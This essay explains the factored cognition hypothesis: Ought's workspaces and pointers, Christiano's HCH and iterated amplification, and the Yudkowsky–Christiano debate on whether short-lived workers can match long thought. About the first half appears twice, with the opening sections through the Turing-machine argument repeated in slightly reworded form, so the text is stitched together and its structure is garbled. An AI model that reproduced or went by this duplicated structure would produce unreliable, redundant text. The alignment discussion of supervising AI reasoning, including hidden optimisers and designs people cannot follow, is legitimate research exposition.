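# The factored cognition hypothesis: can hard thinking be divided into short, context-limited steps?

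## What the factored cognition hypothesis claims

Factored cognition means doing sophisticated reasoning through many small, mostly independent tasks, with a different reasoner on each task and nobody who sees the whole problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that people or machines can divide hard cognitive work in this way and still do it well. The idea grew out of AI alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. But one can also ask whether a crowd of strangers, each working for a few minutes, could have produced a particular proof, legal brief or car design.

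The hypothesis is usually introduced with a thought experiment from *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, the non-profit that named the idea and studied it from 2018. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can look things up, do sums and weigh considerations, but if the question is about a field of physics you've never heard of, you probably won't learn enough in time to say anything useful. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and has 15 minutes of its own time, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. The thought experiment then extends this by giving each copy 100 copies of its own, and so on.

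You have 100 assistants, who have 10,000 assistants between them, who in turn have 1,000,000. Counting you, that makes 1,010,101 workers. At 15 minutes each, they put in about 252,500 hours, or roughly 126 years for somebody who works 2,000 hours a year, but for you, only 15 minutes pass. The dispute is over whether 126 years of work in 15-minute pieces is worth anything like 126 years of continuous work, given that no worker ever has more than 15 minutes to become familiar with anything.

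### Where the idea came from

The assistants come from a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted a way to train AI on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or grade. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explains why the two obvious methods fall short. If you train a model on pairs of tasks and solutions, the training data are only as good as the solutions people can write. Rewarding a model whenever its solution seems good trains it to produce solutions that seem good, whether or not they are.

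Christiano's alternative, iterated distillation and amplification, works in rounds, starting with a fast, untrained model. During amplification, a person takes one short step on a task while asking the model questions. Together they are slow, but should be more capable than either alone. During distillation, the model is trained to reproduce quickly what the two do together. The person then has a better assistant in the next round, so the combination improves again. The procedure can only work if long stretches of thought can be broken into such short steps, so Ought, which had Christiano on its board, studied that question separately.

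Short steps were attractive because they can be recorded. Nobody knows how to write down what goes on in an economist's head over ten years, but it's easy to record which sub-question a person asked after seeing a particular screen of text. In a May 2018 talk on the state of the project, Ought described "workspaces" that each hold one question. The person in a workspace can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Because the workspaces are isolated and everyone leaves after a short time, no hidden state accumulates in anyone's memory from one workspace to the next. Everything one worker passes to another is in writing, so a model can imitate it or a supervisor can inspect it.

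Inspection mattered to Ought as much as imitation did. Any bad outcome from such a system would have to come through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought thought this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour but a much better start than supervising outputs alone. By 2022 Ought was applying the idea to language models. Its primer from that year, also titled *Factored Cognition*, presented decomposition as a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

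(Factored cognition is not an alignment method in its own right, as Ought pointed out in notes on the 2018 talk. If thinking does divide, someone still needs a story about how to train a safe system with the pieces.)

### Workers who never come back

Ought made three simplifying assumptions to narrow the overly broad question of how people should organise their thinking. Workers are well-motivated, so nobody shirks, lies or plays politics. Each worker is available for a short time, say 15 minutes, and then leaves the pool for good. All workers have the same background knowledge.

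The model worker, H, majored in computer science and has no other special knowledge except the instructions she gets in advance. A task appears on her terminal and she types an answer. If she runs out of time, the terminal returns "timeout". This makes H a function from strings to strings, with no memory of any earlier call. H can check whether two sentences imply a third, give a quick impression of how similar two ideas are, or think of one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. She can't, on her own, work out how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good, or write a paper that substantially advances the study of language processing. Ought asks whether an algorithm that makes enough calls to H can do tasks like these.

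The assumption about motives makes this problem easier than the one a real organisation faces, since much of management is about getting people to want the right thing. The time limit makes it much harder. So does the uniform background, at least compared with a firm or laboratory, which would give each piece to someone with years of experience in similar work.

### From a single answer to a tree

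Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the machinery up from almost nothing. Write f(x, n) for the answer that the algorithm gives to task x when it may call H at most n times. The simplest algorithm just asks once:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves whatever H can solve in 15 minutes and nothing else.

Next comes a chain of workers. Each receives the problem, the number of calls that remain, and the partial answer of the worker before. With three calls it looks like this, read from the inside out:

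f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts from a blank, the next revises what she left, and the last one answers. A chain can go on sketching and revising for as long as anyone cares to pay for, but everything it has learned must pass through notes that one worker can write and the next can read inside the time limit. (A relay-programming experiment in 2018 used this arrangement, with ten minutes a turn.)

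Recursion lets workers divide the problem as well as continue it. Ought's example is "What is 351 × 5019?" H might split 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and ask for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 as sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a separate worker, who sees only that sub-question, not the original problem, and can ask sub-questions in turn. The worker with 300 × 5019 might ask another worker for 3 × 5019, get 15,057 back, and add two zeros. H then adds 1,505,700, 250,950 and the remaining 5,019, and replies 1,761,669.

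In the thought experiment the answers come back instantly, but real people take time, and the top worker's 15 minutes would run out before the tree made much progress. One could stop her clock while she waits, but she would keep thinking. She could instead write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but that limits what she can do with them. Ought preferred to let a fresh worker take over the workspace once the answer arrives, which loses any thoughts the previous worker didn't write down. One worker's turn is therefore often shorter than 15 minutes. In the 2018 talk, choosing one action in a workspace was supposed to take a few minutes at most.

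To keep the tree finite, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a sub-question may use. Without a limit the tree becomes what Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH": a person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on forever. An earlier essay, Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives much the same idea as an equation. Let J be an oracle that answers any question immediately, and let R(Q, J) be the answer you would write down after a few days on question Q with J at your disposal. Then J reflects your considered judgment if, for every Q,

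J(Q) = R(Q, J)

That is, thinking a question over with the oracle's help leads you to the same answer the oracle gives. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one such J exists if J may answer partly at random, but it may not be any good. In Christiano's worst case, which also satisfies the equation, an answer acts like a virus, in that whoever reads it gives the same answer to whatever question she is working on. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, and hoped that enough scrutiny at each step would catch milder ones.

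HCH is an ideal that nobody can run. Ought wanted a real mechanism to guarantee, roughly, that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality.

Recursion alone isn't enough, because all information still has to be passed as text inside a question or an answer. A tree of workers couldn't sort a list of a million items, for example, because the list is too long to give to the first worker. Ought's solution is the pointer, a reference to data that a worker can open or pass on unread. With pointers, the worker on the multiplication problem might see only "What is #1 × #2?" She can open #1 and find 300, or pass both pointers to another worker unopened. A worker summarising a book sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Answers can also contain pointers, so a worker can return an essay too long for her to read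 in her 15 minutes.

Large trees also have a reliability problem. If one worker in 10,000 makes a mistake, the tree of 1,010,101 workers contains about a hundred mistakes, and one near the top can spoil the whole answer. Ought's taxonomy includes further devices that could help correct mistakes. Workspaces can stay open after returning an answer, so that later workers can improve them and the corrections spread to whatever depended on them. A worker can also ask for a pointer to the entire tree and have others check it for faults. But reasoning about an enormous computation when each person sees only a small part of it is hard for the same reasons that the original problem was hard. Ought worried that a group might already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before the pointer could help.

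### The version that is trivially true

Recursion (or even a chain) with pointers is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that any computer can. One of Ought's arguments for this uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that sits over one cell of the tape, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can run any other machine's program from a description on the tape.

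Each worker can therefore perform one step of the Turing machine. She needs the table, the current state, the symbol under the head and pointers to the two neighboring cells. She writes a symbol, moves to the next cell, and leaves the remaining steps to other workers. Christiano uses the same approach with his oracle. He takes any computation C that fits into a gigabyte, advances it one step to C′, and asks the oracle for the result of C′.

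If a computer could in principle simulate a physicist working for ten years, then a long enough queue of people could too, and the factored cognition hypothesis would be true. This would hold even if the people had never heard of physics, because they would be human transistors, following rules mechanically without understanding the overall computation. They would add nothing that a chip doesn't, and someone else would have to supply the program. Ought rightly concluded that when the framework fails on a problem, it's because the workers failed to come up, by composing short tasks, with the program that solves it, not because the framework can't run that program.

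The critics want to exclude the same case. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks how people who each live for one day could arrive at a piece of advanced mathematics "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI". In that case, the people would be running an artificial general intelligence without following its thoughts. He calls such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's story of a man who produces fluent Chinese by following written rules but doesn't understand a word of it.

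So the substantive hypothesis is about steps that workers understand as they take them. In notes on its 2018 talk, Ought asked whether complex cognitive tasks decompose into "relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces". I think meaningfulness here is a matter of degree, and Ought expected that in many workspaces the worker would do little more than apply some function to each item of a list, without knowing or caring what the function was for.

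## What the factored cognition hypothesis claims

Factored cognition means doing sophisticated reasoning through many small, mostly independent tasks, with a different reasoner on each task and nobody seeing the whole problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can divide hard cognitive work in this way and still do it well. The idea grew out of AI alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. But one can also ask whether a crowd of strangers with a few minutes each could have produced a given proof, legal brief or car design.

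The idea is usually introduced with a thought experiment from *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, the non-profit that named the idea and studied it from 2018. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You can look things up, do sums and weigh considerations, but if the question is about a field of physics you've never heard of, you probably won't learn enough to say anything useful. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. The process can be repeated by giving every copy 100 copies of its own, and so on.

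You have 100 assistants, who have 10,000 assistants between them, who in turn have 1,000,000. Counting you, that makes 1,010,101 workers. At 15 minutes each, they put in about 252,500 hours, or roughly 126 years for somebody who works 2,000 hours a year, though for you only 15 minutes pass. The dispute is over whether 126 years of work in 15-minute pieces can accomplish close to as much as 126 years of continuous work, given that no one in the tree spends more than 15 minutes getting to know anything.

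### Where the idea came from

The assistants come from a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for training AI on tasks too hard for people to demonstrate or grade. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explains why the two obvious training methods fall short on such tasks. If you train a model on pairs of tasks and solutions, the training data are only as good as the solutions people can write. You could instead reward the model whenever its solution seems good, but then it learns to produce solutions that seem good and may not be.

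Christiano's alternative, iterated distillation and amplification, works in rounds, starting with a fast, untrained model. During amplification, a person takes a single step on some task while putting questions to the model. Together they are slow, but they should be more capable than either alone. During distillation, the model is trained to reproduce quickly what the slow combination does. The person then has a better assistant in the next round, so the combination improves again. The procedure can only work if long stretches of thought can be broken into steps that short, and Ought, which had Christiano on its board, studied that question separately.

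Short steps were attractive because they can be recorded. Nobody knows how to write down what goes on in an economist's head over ten years, but it's easy to write down that a person who saw a particular screen of text asked a particular sub-question. In a May 2018 talk on the state of the project, Ought described "workspaces" that each hold one question. The person in a workspace can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in their own workspaces. Because the workspaces are isolated and everyone leaves after a short time, no hidden state accumulates in anyone's memory. Everything one worker passes to another is in writing, so a model can imitate it or a supervisor can inspect it.

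Ought cared as much about inspecting reasoning as about imitating it. Any bad outcome from such a system would have to come through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought thought this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a much better start than supervising outputs alone. By 2022 Ought was applying the idea to language models, and its primer of that year, also titled *Factored Cognition*, presented decomposition as a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

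(Factored cognition is not an alignment method in its own right, as Ought pointed out in notes on the 2018 talk. If thinking does divide, someone still needs a story about how to train a safe system with the pieces.)

### Workers who never come back

The question of how people should organise their thinking is very broad, so Ought narrowed it with three simplifying assumptions. First, workers are well-motivated and don't shirk, lie or play politics. Second, each worker is available for a short time, say 15 minutes, and then leaves the pool for good. Third, all workers have the same background knowledge.

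The model worker, H, majored in computer science and has no other special knowledge except the instructions she gets in advance. She types an answer to each task that appears on her terminal, which returns "timeout" if she runs out of time. This makes H a function from strings to strings, with no memory of earlier calls. H can check whether two sentences imply a third, or think of one way the first step of a plan could go wrong. She can't, on her own, work out how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good, or write a paper that substantially advances the study of language processing. Ought asks whether an algorithm that makes enough calls to H can do tasks like these.

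The assumption about motives makes this easier than the problem a real organisation faces, since much of management is about getting people to want the right thing. The time limit makes it much harder. The uniform background also makes it harder than it would be in a firm or a laboratory, which would give each piece to someone with years of experience on similar pieces.

### From a single answer to a tree

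Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the machinery up from almost nothing. Write f(x, n) for the answer that the algorithm gives to task x when it may call H at most n times. The simplest algorithm just asks once:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves whatever H can solve in 15 minutes and nothing else.

Next comes a chain of workers. Each receives the problem, the number of calls that remain, and the partial answer of the worker before. With three calls it looks like this, read from the inside out:

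f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker starts from a blank, the next revises what she left, and the last one answers. A chain can go on sketching and revising for as long as anyone cares to pay for it, but everything the workers have learned must pass through notes that one of them can write and the next can read inside the time limit. (A relay-programming experiment in 2018 used this arrangement, with ten minutes a turn.)

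Recursion lets workers divide the problem as well as continue it. Ought's example is "What is 351 × 5019?" H might split 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and ask for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 as sub-questions. Each goes to a separate worker, who sees only that sub-question, not the original problem, and can ask further sub-questions. The worker with 300 × 5019 might ask for 3 × 5019, get 15,057 back, and add two zeros. H then adds the two answers, 1,505,700 and 250,950, to the remaining 5,019 and replies 1,761,669.

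In the thought experiment the answers come back instantly, but real people take time, and the top worker's 15 minutes would run out before the workers below her had made much progress. One could stop her clock while she waits, but she would keep thinking. She could instead write a small program to combine the answers, but that would limit what she can do with them. Ought preferred to let a fresh worker take over the workspace once the answer arrives, which loses whatever the previous worker had in mind but didn't write down. So the real unit of work is often shorter than 15 minutes. In the 2018 talk, Ought wanted the choice of a single action to take a few minutes at most.

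To keep the tree finite, each worker has a budget of calls and decides how much of it a sub-question may use. Without a limit the tree becomes what Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH": a person who can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on forever. An earlier essay, Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives much the same idea as an equation. Let J be an oracle that answers any question immediately, and let R(Q, J) be the answer you would write down after a few days on question Q with J at your disposal. Then J reflects your considered judgment if, for every Q,

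J(Q) = R(Q, J)

That is, if you think a question over with the oracle's help, you reach the same answer the oracle would give. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that at least one such J exists, if J may answer partly at random, but it doesn't ensure that J's answers are good. Christiano's worst case is an answer that acts like a virus, making anyone who reads it give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. A J that always gives this answer also satisfies the equation. He thought so extreme an outcome unlikely, and hoped that enough scrutiny of each step would catch milder ones.

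HCH is an ideal that nobody can run. Ought wanted a real mechanism to guarantee, roughly, that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality.

Recursion alone is not enough, because workers can still pass information only as text inside a question or an answer. They couldn't sort a list of a million items, for example, because the list would be too long to give to the first worker. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are references to data that a worker can either open or pass on unread. The worker on the multiplication problem might see only "What is #1 × #2?" She can open #1 and find 300, or pass both pointers to another worker unopened. A worker with a book to summarise sees the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Answers can also contain pointers, so a worker can return a document far longer than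 she could read in her 15 minutes.

Large trees also have a reliability problem. If one worker in 10,000 makes a mistake, a tree of 1,010,101 workers contains about a hundred mistakes, and one near the top can spoil the whole answer. Ought's taxonomy includes devices that bear on this problem. Workspaces can stay open after returning an answer, so that later workers can improve them and the corrections spread to whatever depended on them. A worker can also ask for a pointer to the entire tree and set others to look for faults in it. But reasoning about an enormous computation when each person sees only a small part of it is probably hard for the same reasons as the original problem, and Ought worried that a group might already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before such a pointer could help.

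### The version that is trivially true

Pointers combined with recursion, or even with a simple chain, make the system computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. One of Ought's arguments for this uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that sits over one cell of the tape, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and symbol determines which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine from a description on the tape.

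Each worker can therefore perform one step. She needs the table, the current state, the symbol under the head and a pointer to the cell on either side. She writes her symbol, moves to the next cell, and leaves the rest to the next worker. Christiano uses his oracle in the same way. He takes any computation C that fits into a gigabyte, advances it one step to C′, and asks the oracle for the result of C′.

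If a computer could in principle simulate a physicist at work for ten years, then a long enough queue of people could too, even if none of them had heard of physics, and the factored cognition hypothesis would be true. But these workers would be human transistors, following rules mechanically without understanding the overall computation. They would add nothing that a computer chip doesn't, and somebody else would have to supply the program. Ought rightly concluded that when the framework fails on a problem, it is because the workers failed to come up with the program that solves it by composing short tasks, not because the framework can't run that program.

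Critics want to exclude the same case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018, which includes Christiano's replies) how people who each live for one day could arrive at a piece of advanced mathematics "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI". An AGI here is an artificial general intelligence whose thoughts they don't follow. He calls the resulting organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's story of a man who produces Chinese by following written rules without understanding it.

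The substantive hypothesis is about steps that workers take with understanding. In the notes on its talk, Ought asks whether complex cognitive tasks decompose into "relatively small, semantically meaningful pieces". "Meaningful" has to be a matter of degree, because Ought itself expected that many workers would do little more than apply some function to each item of a list, without knowing or caring what the function was for. Such a worker is pretty close to a transistor, but the case isn't trivial, because someone else in the tree chose the function and could explain why. In Ought's pattern for this, a worker first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?", gets back a pointer #2, and only then asks for the result of applying #2 to #1, so the plan also comes from short tasks. The two sides disagree mostly about whether short tasks can produce good plans.

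### Step length, cost and scope

Even if we exclude division into transistor-level steps, people use the name "factored cognition hypothesis" for several different claims, and those who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The length of a step varies widely. The relay programmers had ten minutes, and Ought's H has 15. Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about workers who live for a day because, as Yudkowsky understood the plan, a training set of month-long episodes would contain too few examples. Christiano's essay on considered judgment allows a few days per question. An eight-hour day is as long as 32 of Ought's sessions, and Yudkowsky grants that a smart worker who arrives knowing only arithmetic could understand algebra by the evening, which nobody would expect in 15 minutes.

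Extra workers may also stop helping if each worker's ability or time falls below some threshold. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies the child could consult, and that his own judgment wouldn't be reasonable either if he had only a few seconds per question. With a few days, he thinks, there is time to ask how to approach a question and to digest the reply. Nobody knows where 15 minutes falls between those. If 15-minute workers can do something, day-long workers can do it too, since they can always stop early, but a failure at ten minutes is much weaker evidence about what workers could do with a day.

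Ought was willing to consider very large numbers of calls to H, including decompositions that take exponentially many steps. This is compatible with the much tighter limits on slowdown that Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss, because those limits apply to the finished AI system, which has to compete with other AI systems. In their exchange, Yudkowsky asks for something nearer a 20-to-1 slowdown than a 1,000,000-to-1 slowdown, and Christiano answers that even a tenfold slowdown would be "almost totally doomed". Nobody intends to run the exponential tree of calls, since the trained model is supposed to give the same answers directly.

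The approach therefore depends heavily on the training. Ought noted that if a task takes exponentially many steps, automating 90 percent of them doesn't help, and the model has to replace whole subtrees at once. It also expected this to be difficult in some domains almost regardless of what anyone tried. Evidence that a tree of some finite size could solve a task is therefore only partial evidence that people could afford to build a system that solves it.

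The last difference is in scope. In the most ambitious version, Ought asks whether one simple algorithm f exists such that, for every task x and every other method g of solving it, f(x, n) does at least as well as g for some number of calls n. The same f must work for every task, because an f that varied with the task could have the solution built in, and the claim would be trivial again. Ought didn't regard even this as a crisp question, since for complex tasks a person can't just look at two solutions and see which is better. It also thought it reasonable to expect the answer to be no. A yes would mean that H and f could match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and that people who never learn anything for longer than 15 minutes could do any task that people now master through years of learning.

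In the 2018 talk, Ought first asks whether factored cognition can match the ability of a single person who works over time, "for essentially all important tasks", and only then whether big enough trees can outdo every other systematic approach. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky makes the more modest claim that people, even with only a short time, will eventually converge to "good enough answers to the questions we face". One problem that nobody can divide would refute the claim about every task and every method. To refute Christiano's version, a critic would also have to show that the problem is one of the questions we face, or that many of those questions are like it.

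## The case that hard thinking can be divided

Most of the case for the hypothesis comes from Christiano. He made much of it in 2018, in comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where he replied to people who doubted that a crowd could do a scientist's work. His arguments there are mostly independent of each other.

### A year of thought as a chain of weeks

One commenter asked how anyone could divide up a problem like how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter thought this would take a competent scientist at least a year of general reasoning, building up new knowledge and drawing further conclusions from it, and that people who each worked only briefly could do it only by acting as human transistors. Christiano replied by asking whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week, one after another, really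 couldn't match one scientist who thinks for a year.

The question is persuasive because the single scientist doesn't work continuously for a year either. She stops for nights and weekends, and by autumn she has forgotten half of what she tried in March. Each Monday she resumes from her notes and whatever she remembers. If good notes could replace all of that memory, 52 scientists working a week each in turn could match her year. Christiano allows 100,000 weeks, or about 1,900 years, so even if 99.9 percent of that time were wasted, nearly two years of useful work would remain.

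He also sketched what the scientists would do. Different people can look into each of the possible approaches to uploading. To judge an approach, you check it against constraints, go through its steps and build models of the relevant phenomena. Building a model means comparing hypotheses, and testing a hypothesis means comparing it with many observations. Christiano granted that some effort is lost at every split, but he saw no reason why one person would have to do all the work.

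The commenter largely conceded the point, and even thought it plausible that large teams with a week each could replicate any intellectual progress humans have made. But the commenter then shortened the time again, replacing each one-week scientist with 10,000,000 scientists who have ten minutes each, or a trillion in all. Those ten million scientists would have about 1.7 million hours between them, and the commenter still didn't believe they could do one scientist's week of work without acting like transistors in a computer.

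So the argument assumes that whatever a mind carries from one week to the next can go into notes, and that a newcomer can absorb the notes and still have time to work. This is plausible for week-long sessions but less plausible for shorter ones, because once catching up takes the whole session, adding more sessions doesn't help. The comparison with a year doesn't show how short a session must be for that to happen, and Ought's 15 minutes is much closer to the case the commenter rejected than to the one the commenter accepted.

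The argument also assumes that the scientists arrive with years of study behind them. Even if Christiano is right about the 100,000, it is still an open question whether short-lived workers could replace that study. Christiano himself could imagine the chain failing on problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people have to manipulate intuitively. He could also imagine it failing if each worker could take in fewer than 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters.

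### Formal knowledge and intuition

Yudkowsky once offered calculus as an example of understanding that a crowd couldn't share. Christiano replied that a crowd can share anything people can formalise, because formal representations are easy to distribute. In his view, intuition lets people quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to reach formally, but a group with plenty of workers can use the slower method.

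Take the derivative of x² sin x. Someone fluent in calculus writes down 2x sin x + x² cos x almost without thinking. Now give the problem to a worker who has only the product rule in front of her, which for two functions u and v gives

(uv)′ = u′v + uv′

She sets u = x² and v = sin x and asks two other workers for u′ and v′. They find 2x and cos x in a table, and she combines the results. None of them needs an intuition for rates of change, and each can check her own step.

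I'd call this a good argument about carrying out a method and a weaker one about finding it. Somebody had to decide that a derivative was worth taking. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten legal moves at each. There are then 10⁵⁰ routes, and a mathematician who can see at a glance that nine of the ten moves are hopeless has more than a head start. Workers could ask sub-questions about which move looks promising, but then the argument needs them to have good judgment about moves as well as the rules. (Whether search can make up for a missing insight is a problem of its own.)

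Christiano also acknowledged that workers who only manipulate a theory formally may be unable to tell whether it just makes predictions. The theory might contain an optimiser, a process that pursues a goal of its own and could work against them. He proposed making inspection of the theory a further task and dividing that too.

This could become circular, since the inspectors might also need theories they don't understand. Christiano thought it wouldn't, because inspection should be the easier job. To understand a hidden optimiser, the inspectors need only the kinds of search that the optimiser runs to make sense of the world. Each inspection would then rest on simpler ones until the workers reach something they can check directly. This argument seems right for an optimiser that reasons in steps people could follow, but for any other kind it assumes much of what the factored cognition hypothesis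 is supposed to establish.

### Theories held in parts

A related worry is that one person has to understand a whole theory before anyone can use it. The commenter who accepted the one-week scientists did so partly because a week seemed long enough for each of them to take in everything learned so far. Christiano thought a group could divide the theory. His example is a theory in which reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker can be responsible for A and another for B.

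A toy version uses whole numbers from 0 to 14. Constraint A requires a remainder of 2 when the number is divided by 3, and constraint B requires a remainder of 3 when it is divided by 5. Only 8 satisfies both. A worker who knows only A can rule out 7, and a worker who knows only B can rule out 11. Someone who knows neither constraint can find the answer by sending candidates to both workers, so the group uses the whole "theory" although no member has seen all of it.

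Christiano then asked doubters what a person can do with knowledge in their own head that a group can't do when each member holds part of it. The question is fair, and "understanding" is a weak answer unless someone can say what that understanding lets a person do.

But the toy problem is easy because there are only 15 candidates and the workers can test each constraint separately. By contrast, Einstein derived special relativity from two postulates together, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that the speed of light doesn't depend on how its source moves. Newton's mechanics already satisfied the first, and physicists who believed that light travels through a stationary ether already accepted the second. The surprising results, such as moving clocks running slow, come from combining the two, so a worker who has only one postulate has no reason to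 suspect them.

In that case both postulates fit on an index card, so a third worker can hold the pair and start deriving. Christiano's argument also has to cover theories in which A and B are each too big to fit on one. The workers must then pass consequences back and forth, and the division works only if a few short messages carry everything that A implies for B. Another commenter doubted this, expecting that the working state in the creative scientific and engineering problems people care most about would be too large and too hard to compress for short-lived workers to hand on. Christiano asked for specific examples of such knowledge in modern science. Without a good way to measure how much information must pass between two halves of a theory, neither side can do much more than trade examples.

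### Why the cost of the tree may not matter

All of this is extremely wasteful, so Christiano's case relies on distillation, which replaces the tree with a trained model. His template is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo has a neural network that quickly suggests moves and a search procedure that looks ahead to find better ones. Training teaches the network to predict what the search would find, and the next search then starts from the improved network. After enough rounds, the network instantly suggests moves that once took a long search to find.

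The same method applied to people would save a great deal of labour. Suppose the person in each round can ask up to 100 questions, as in Ought's thought experiment. In the first round, the model learns to imitate the person working alone. Each later round adds a level to the tree it imitates, so 15 more rounds would produce a model that answers like a tree with 10³⁰ workers at the bottom. Each training example would need at most one person and 100 calls to the current model.

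One objection to the tree is that its workers pass information only up and down, whereas a Go player who notices something in one line of play will use it in another. Christiano replied that a worker who needs the results of another branch can run that whole branch again as a sub-question. This would be absurd with human workers, but during training only a handful of workers run at once and the model supplies the other workers' answers, so the repetition takes almost no extra computation.

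This works only if each round of training preserves nearly everything. If the model kept 95 percent of the good answers in each round and later rounds never repaired the losses, fewer than half would be left after 15 rounds. Later rounds might well repair some of the losses, since a person with 100 helpers can check their answers against each other, but this isn't guaranteed.

Even if the training works, all this removes an objection but doesn't give a reason to think any particular problem can be divided. It also makes the hypothesis awkward to test. If 50 people with 15 minutes each fail to solve a puzzle, a defender can always answer that the tree was too small. That answer is valid in principle, but it means experiments with affordable numbers of people can support the hypothesis much more easily than they can refute it.

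### The universality threshold

The most ambitious argument is that people may already reason well enough that the only limits on what they can work out are how many of them there are and how much time they have. Ought calls this level of ability a "universality threshold", and people would have to be above it for the most ambitious version of the hypothesis to be true.

Computers have a threshold like this. Any number of adding machines can still only add, while even a simple universal machine can match any other computer if it has enough time and memory. Thinking may have a similar threshold, so that a person who can break up a question, judge the answers and notice when a method isn't working might need only more copies to get wherever longer thought would get. The analogy doesn't prove this, because H would meet the computing threshold even if each copy did only what a transistor does.

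Yudkowsky's counterexample is a different, hypothetical Go program, a neural network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a point. A second network could be trained to predict the first network's result after 100 iterations and continue from there. But if the first network stops improving, so does the whole process. AlphaGo avoids this because the rules of Go determine who won, and that result corrects the network from outside. A group thinking about an open question has no such outside check and can rely only on its own judgment of its progress.

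Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't consider that much of a limit. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who live for a single day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Neither denied that enough copies of a good enough reasoner could achieve a great deal, but they disagreed about how good and how long-lived each copy has to be.

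In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano gives an example of why this matters for AI. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. You can approve the design and see what happens, or you can refuse it. If you always refuse, you give up many things the AI could do for you. A universal team of people would have another option, because it could work out whatever the AI had worked out.

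Christiano later tried to define this property in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which compares a question-answering system, such as a very large team, with an arbitrary computer program C. This requires saying what C believes. For example, if C outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, you can credit C with knowing that the number is prime. Christiano wants the team to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

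To say what "better informed" means, he starts from your own expectations, written E. Let E₁ be the team's expectations and E₂ the program's. The team dominates the program, from your point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose you learn that the team puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and the program puts it at 30 percent. If the team dominates, your own estimate should be 70 percent, because the team has already taken account of anything useful the program knows. A method of building teams is universal if, for every program, it produces a team that dominates it. Christiano mostly wants the team to be only slightly more powerful than the program, since otherwise the property would be much less useful.

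The hard cases are programs that search for a prediction rule which fits past data and then apply it to new questions. Suppose the rule reasons from axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The team can follow the deductions and see that the axioms make the past observations likely. By Bayes' theorem,

P(axioms | observations) ∝ P(observations | axioms) × P(axioms)

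so the team becomes more confident in the axioms, and it can then deduce whatever the program deduced.

It's harder if the rule simulates a room atom by atom and the room contains Alice and Bob, because the team then has to find out which patterns of atoms are Alice and what they imply about her. Christiano hopes this isn't much harder than finding the physics in the first place, since physics that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection between atoms and people.

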